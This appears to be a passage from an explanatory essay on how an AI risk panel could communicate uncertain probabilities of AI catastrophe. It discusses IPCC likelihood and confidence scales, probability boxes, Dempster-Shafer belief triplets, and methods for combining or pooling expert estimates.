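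Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, connect the two scales to Ellsberg's work on ambiguity. The likelihood scale covers uncertainty that a probability can express, while higher confidence corresponds closely to lower ambiguity. Kopp and colleagues also explain that the IPCC produced the sea-level figures by enclosing the probability distributions that different methods gave in a probability box, or p-box. At each percentile, the box runs from the lowest value in any of the distributions to the highest.

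For example, suppose one model gives a 66% chance of a rise between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, with a 17% chance on each side, and another gives the same chances for 0.6 to 1.2 metres. The likely range from the box is then 0.5 to 1.2 metres, and both models give at least a 66% chance that the rise will fall within it. The box gets wider as the models disagree more.

For a yes-or-no event, a p-box is just a range of probabilities. But an AI panel could ask about a quantity, such as the number of people AI will kill by 2050, and show a range of probabilities for each death toll. Readers could then choose their own threshold for a catastrophe.

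The IPCC made one box from methods in which it had medium confidence, and a wider one that added a model of collapsing ice cliffs and a survey of expert judgement. It gave the wider box low confidence because the evidence for the added processes is weak. In Hill's scheme of nested ranges, by contrast, the widest range has the highest confidence because it excludes the least. Both uses of "confidence" make sense, but an AI panel that wrote "1% to 30% (low confidence)" would have to explain which one it meant.

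Caveats in earlier reports were easily missed. In 2007 the IPCC declined to say how likely faster ice loss was, and left it out of its projected totals. Kopp and colleagues think this may have led some users to plan only for what the totals included. In 2013 the IPCC gave a "likely" range, meaning one with a probability of about 66%. Four of five regional assessments that used the figures without an IPCC author to guide them treated the range as having a 90% probability. The 2021 authors therefore tried to show the ambiguity in the main tables and figures as well as in the surrounding text.

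### How readers understand the words

Most people don't read the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each expressed. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A panel that calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" could therefore alarm readers more than it meant to.

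Printing the numbers next to the words raised the share of people who understood the terms as intended from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) instead redefines the terms, using cut-offs derived from the way people ordinarily use them. Budescu reports that about 40% of British and Australian answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. With either change, most readers still inferred the wrong range.

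Even the experts who write IPCC reports have trouble matching likelihood phrases to their official probability ranges. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they would attach to various phrases. The table shows how many of their ranges fell within the official ones.

| Phrase | High confidence | Medium confidence |
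|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

The authors gave wider ranges, with ends closer to 50%, when the phrase came with medium confidence. This is officially a mistake, because the two scales are supposed to be separate. But it is understandable, since someone told that the evidence for a range is only moderate has reason to allow for values outside it. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC kept the same framework after 2010 even though critics found the distinctions between its scales unclear.

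It is also unclear whose belief a likelihood term expresses. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, notes that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with Bayesian statistics and others with frequentist methods, which don't produce degrees of belief. He concludes that the terms show only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according to some method. An AI panel would have few such methods, so its likelihoods would have to express the members' own judgement.

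Authors also seldom use the lower end of the confidence scale. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses 770 findings from US national climate assessments, which also label confidence in their findings. Only 13 are labeled low confidence, while about three quarters are labeled high or very high. The IPCC guidance reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, so it would allow one about AI catastrophe. But authors have mostly used the format where the evidence is much better than it is there.

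Intelligence agencies use similar lists of words but assign them different probabilities. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, whereas the IPCC defines it as 66% to 100%. The directive also bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. Its scale shares a drawback with other verbal scales, since a 1% chance and a 4% chance fall under the same term.

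### A die with three hidden faces

Some researchers would replace the single probability with separate measures of the evidence on each side. Lohn (2026) recommends this for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. His proposal uses a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed.

Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your *belief* that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four do, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you assume that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

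For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is their certainty that it won't, and I is their ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = C + I = 1 - N.$$

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn would find an expert's triplet by asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, then treating the remainder as ignorance.

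For a single expert and a single event, a triplet contains the same information as a range. The die could have between one and four stars, so the chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A range of 1% to 30% corresponds to [0.01, 0.70, 0.29], which also describes the urn that matched the flood forecaster's range. The benefit of Lohn's format is that it makes an expert consider the evidence on each side separately. He warns that belief and plausibility may stop being the ends of a range once someone combines conflicting reports.

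A single probability can hide very different triplets. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. An expert with the first triplet knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe would be a matter of chance, like drawing a spade from a pack of cards, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing. The plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

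Lohn suggests that something like this might explain part of the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whose probabilities he gives as 0.001 and 0.25. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] produce those figures with the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. Groups with these triplets would disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. This is mathematically possible, but Lohn acknowledges that the groups' stated reasons suggest their beliefs differed too.

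### Turning a triplet into a probability

The second expert probably should not report 25%. The formula leaves out I, which amounts to assuming that the evidence the expert lacks would split between the two sides in the same proportion as the known evidence. That is a reasonable guess for a die, whose hidden faces may well resemble the visible ones, but much less reasonable when the known evidence is 0.4% of the total.

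The obvious alternative splits the ignorance evenly, so that $p = C + I/2$. For the second expert, that gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5. The table compares the two conversions.

| Triplet | C/(C+N) | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| A range of 1% to 30%: [0.01, 0.70, 0.29] | 1.4% | 15.5% |
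| [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% |

The last row shows the most serious problem with Lohn's formula. The expert has some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, yet the formula gives a catastrophe a probability of 1.

Lohn notes that, from a Bayesian perspective, ignorance acts as a starting probability of 50%, and the evidence then moves the estimate according to the ratio of C to N. But then a C of 0.001 and an N of 0.003 move the estimate to 25%, just as 0.25 and 0.75 do, even though there is 1/250 as much evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly between C and N avoids this, because the estimate stays near 50% until there is substantial evidence.

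However, the result of an even split depends on how the expert lists the outcomes. If the second expert splits the ignorance equally among extinction, a lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe, the chance of some catastrophe rises from 50% to about 67%. The same problem arose with the ice in clouds. Neither conversion follows from the evidence alone, so an expert who has a triplet should report all of it.

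Readers also need the triplet's figures for both catastrophe and no catastrophe. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to stronger policies. But for the second expert, the plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.997 and the plausibility of *no* catastrophe is even higher, at 0.999. A high plausibility may show only that nobody has much evidence against a claim.

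### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert says 15% and another says 20%. To combine their views with Lohn's methods, an analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent belief that no catastrophe will happen or ignorance about whether one will.

The analyst then multiplies each part of the first triplet by each part of the second. If both parts favour catastrophe, or one does and the other is ignorance, the product counts towards catastrophe. The same goes for no catastrophe. If both parts are ignorance, the product is ignorance, and if one part favours catastrophe and the other opposes it, the product is conflict:

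$$K = C_1N_2 + N_1C_2.$$

Dempster's rule removes the conflicting mass $K$ and divides the remaining masses by $1-K$ so that they sum to 1. Yager's rule adds $K$ to the mass assigned to ignorance.

If each expert assigns the remaining weight to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict is (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29. Dempster's rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule leaves belief at 0.03 but raises plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

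If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. These don't conflict, so the two rules agree. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so belief is 0.32. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe.

Lohn also considers an analyst who treats the remainder as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, but regards each expert as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

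| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| No catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| No catastrophe, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two statements can therefore produce a belief of 3% or 32%, depending on a choice that the experts may never have discussed.

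When neither expert reports any ignorance, Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% to 4.2%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for someone who starts at 50% and treats each report as separate evidence. Both reports are below 50%, so both count as evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined estimate is lower than either. If everyone had started at 10%, both reports would be evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would combine them to 28%. For an event without a base rate, it is hard to say which starting point is right.

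Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. AI experts mostly read the same papers and follow the same models, so multiplying their reports counts much of the evidence more than once. The error grows quickly with the size of the panel. If ten experts all say 20%, Dempster's rule doesn't give a sensible summary of their views. It gives a probability of about one in a million if the remaining 80% means no catastrophe, and a combined belief of 89% if it means ignorance.

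Lohn calls the variety of techniques, and the strange results they can produce, an important shortcoming, and says that no rule is always best. In a well-known kind of example due to Lotfi Zadeh, two experts strongly disagree. Suppose one is 99% sure that the main danger from AI is terrorism, the other is 99% sure that it is war, and both give accidents 1%. Under Dempster's rule, the main danger is then certain to be accidents, because that is the only answer both experts consider possible.

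Lohn also concedes that experts may find it no easier to judge certainty and ignorance than to judge probability, and that they have had less practice. He recommends the format mainly for thinking and communicating clearly about risk, and doesn't claim it is more accurate. His two questions are useful for that purpose even if nobody combines the answers.

### Averaging and pooling odds

When experts interpret the same evidence differently, an analyst needs a compromise between their views, which the two rules above don't provide. The simplest is the average, which for 15% and 20% is 17.5%. Another is logarithmic pooling, which Lohn recommends for experts who share their evidence. For a yes-or-no event with equal weights, the analyst converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean. With two experts,

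$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}}.$$

For 15% and 20%, this gives 17.4%, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters a great deal when experts' estimates are far apart. For the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, the average is 10.06% but the pooled estimate is 1.7%. A government would buy the safeguard that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if it used the average, but not if it used the pooled estimate.

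The average is right if one of the two estimates is correct and each is equally likely to be. It depends mostly on the higher estimate, since changing 0.12% to 0.0012% would hardly affect it. Pooled odds respond to proportional differences, so they give a very low estimate much more influence. A single expert who says 0% brings the pooled estimate down to zero, whatever the others say.

Pooling odds has one clear advantage, called external Bayesianity. The result is the same whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would move the two groups to 1.2% and 71%, which pool to 15%. Updating the original pooled estimate of 1.7% also gives 15%. With averages, updating first gives 36% and averaging first gives 53%. Lohn describes this property as meaning that the order in which an analyst adds experts doesn't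 matter, but order doesn't matter for a plain average either if the analyst keeps track of the weights.

Lohn's version of pooling also works for triplets. The two experts with 30% reliability have triplets of [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], which pool to [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Ignorance stays at 0.7, whereas Dempster's rule reduces it to 0.5 because it treats the second expert as a new source of evidence.

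Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, which may make their ranges too narrow. They suggest that panel members write down their own assessments before any discussion.

### Conflicting experts and unsure experts

A panel could skip pooling and report the spread of its members' estimates, such as "1% to 30%". But the spread may not match any member's own range, since each may be sure of a different number. And if every member has a range of 1% to 30% but reports only the midpoint, the spread is zero.

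People also respond differently when experts disagree than when they give the same range. In an experiment in Paris, 61 engineering students imagined facing a possible loss of €1,000 after two experts had assessed the risk. The table shows the average certain loss that the students found as bad as the gamble.

| What the experts say about the risk | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|
| Both say 0% to 20% | €221 |
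| Both say 10% | €146 |
| One says 0%, the other says 20% | €102 |

The students treated the shared range like a known risk of 19%, and the conflict like a known risk of 6%. At the other end of the scale, they treated a conflict between 80% and 100% as a higher risk than a shared range of 80% to 100%. There were no clear differences for less extreme probabilities. The experimenters think the differences appeared at the extremes because an expert who says 0% or 100% sounds certain, and people give extra weight to certainty.

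A second experiment, in Rotterdam, gave a similar but weaker result. Students treated a range of 0% to 20% that experts agreed on like a known risk of 16%, while their response to conflicting experts did not differ reliably from their response to a known risk of 10%. When asked directly for probabilities, students answered close to the midpoint in both situations, so the explanation about certainty has only modest support. The losses in both experiments were hypothetical, and earlier studies had disagreed about whether conflict and imprecision have different effects.

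The results still give AI panels a reason to publish each member's estimate or range, since readers could make very different decisions from "0% to 20%" depending on the individual estimates behind it. They also suggest that an expert who pretends to be certain could gain influence over readers as well as the pooled odds.

The table compares the main formats, using estimates for an AI catastrophe as examples.

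| Format | Example | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 7% | One belief that others can score and use | The weight of evidence, and any imprecision |
| Probability word | "Very unlikely" | A rough range, if readers know the definition | The difference between 0.1% and 7% |
| Range | 1% to 30% | How imprecise the belief is | Whether some values deserve more weight |
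| Likelihood and confidence | "Very unlikely (low confidence)" | Probability and evidence as separate things | Much of that separation, once people read it |
| Nested ranges | 5% to 9% (low confidence), 1% to 30% (high confidence) | How the range widens as the reader demands more confidence | Simplicity, and comparability if experts use the levels differently |
| Probability box | A range of probabilities for each death toll | Imprecision about the scale of harm | Which distribution within the box is most credible |
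| Triplet | [0.01, 0.70, 0.29] | Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance | A single probability, unless the reader adds an assumption |
| Pooled estimate | 1.7%, from 0.12% and 20% | One number for the whole panel | Disagreement, and each member's own doubt |
| List of estimates | 0.12% and 20% | How far the members disagree | Each member's own doubt, unless they give ranges |
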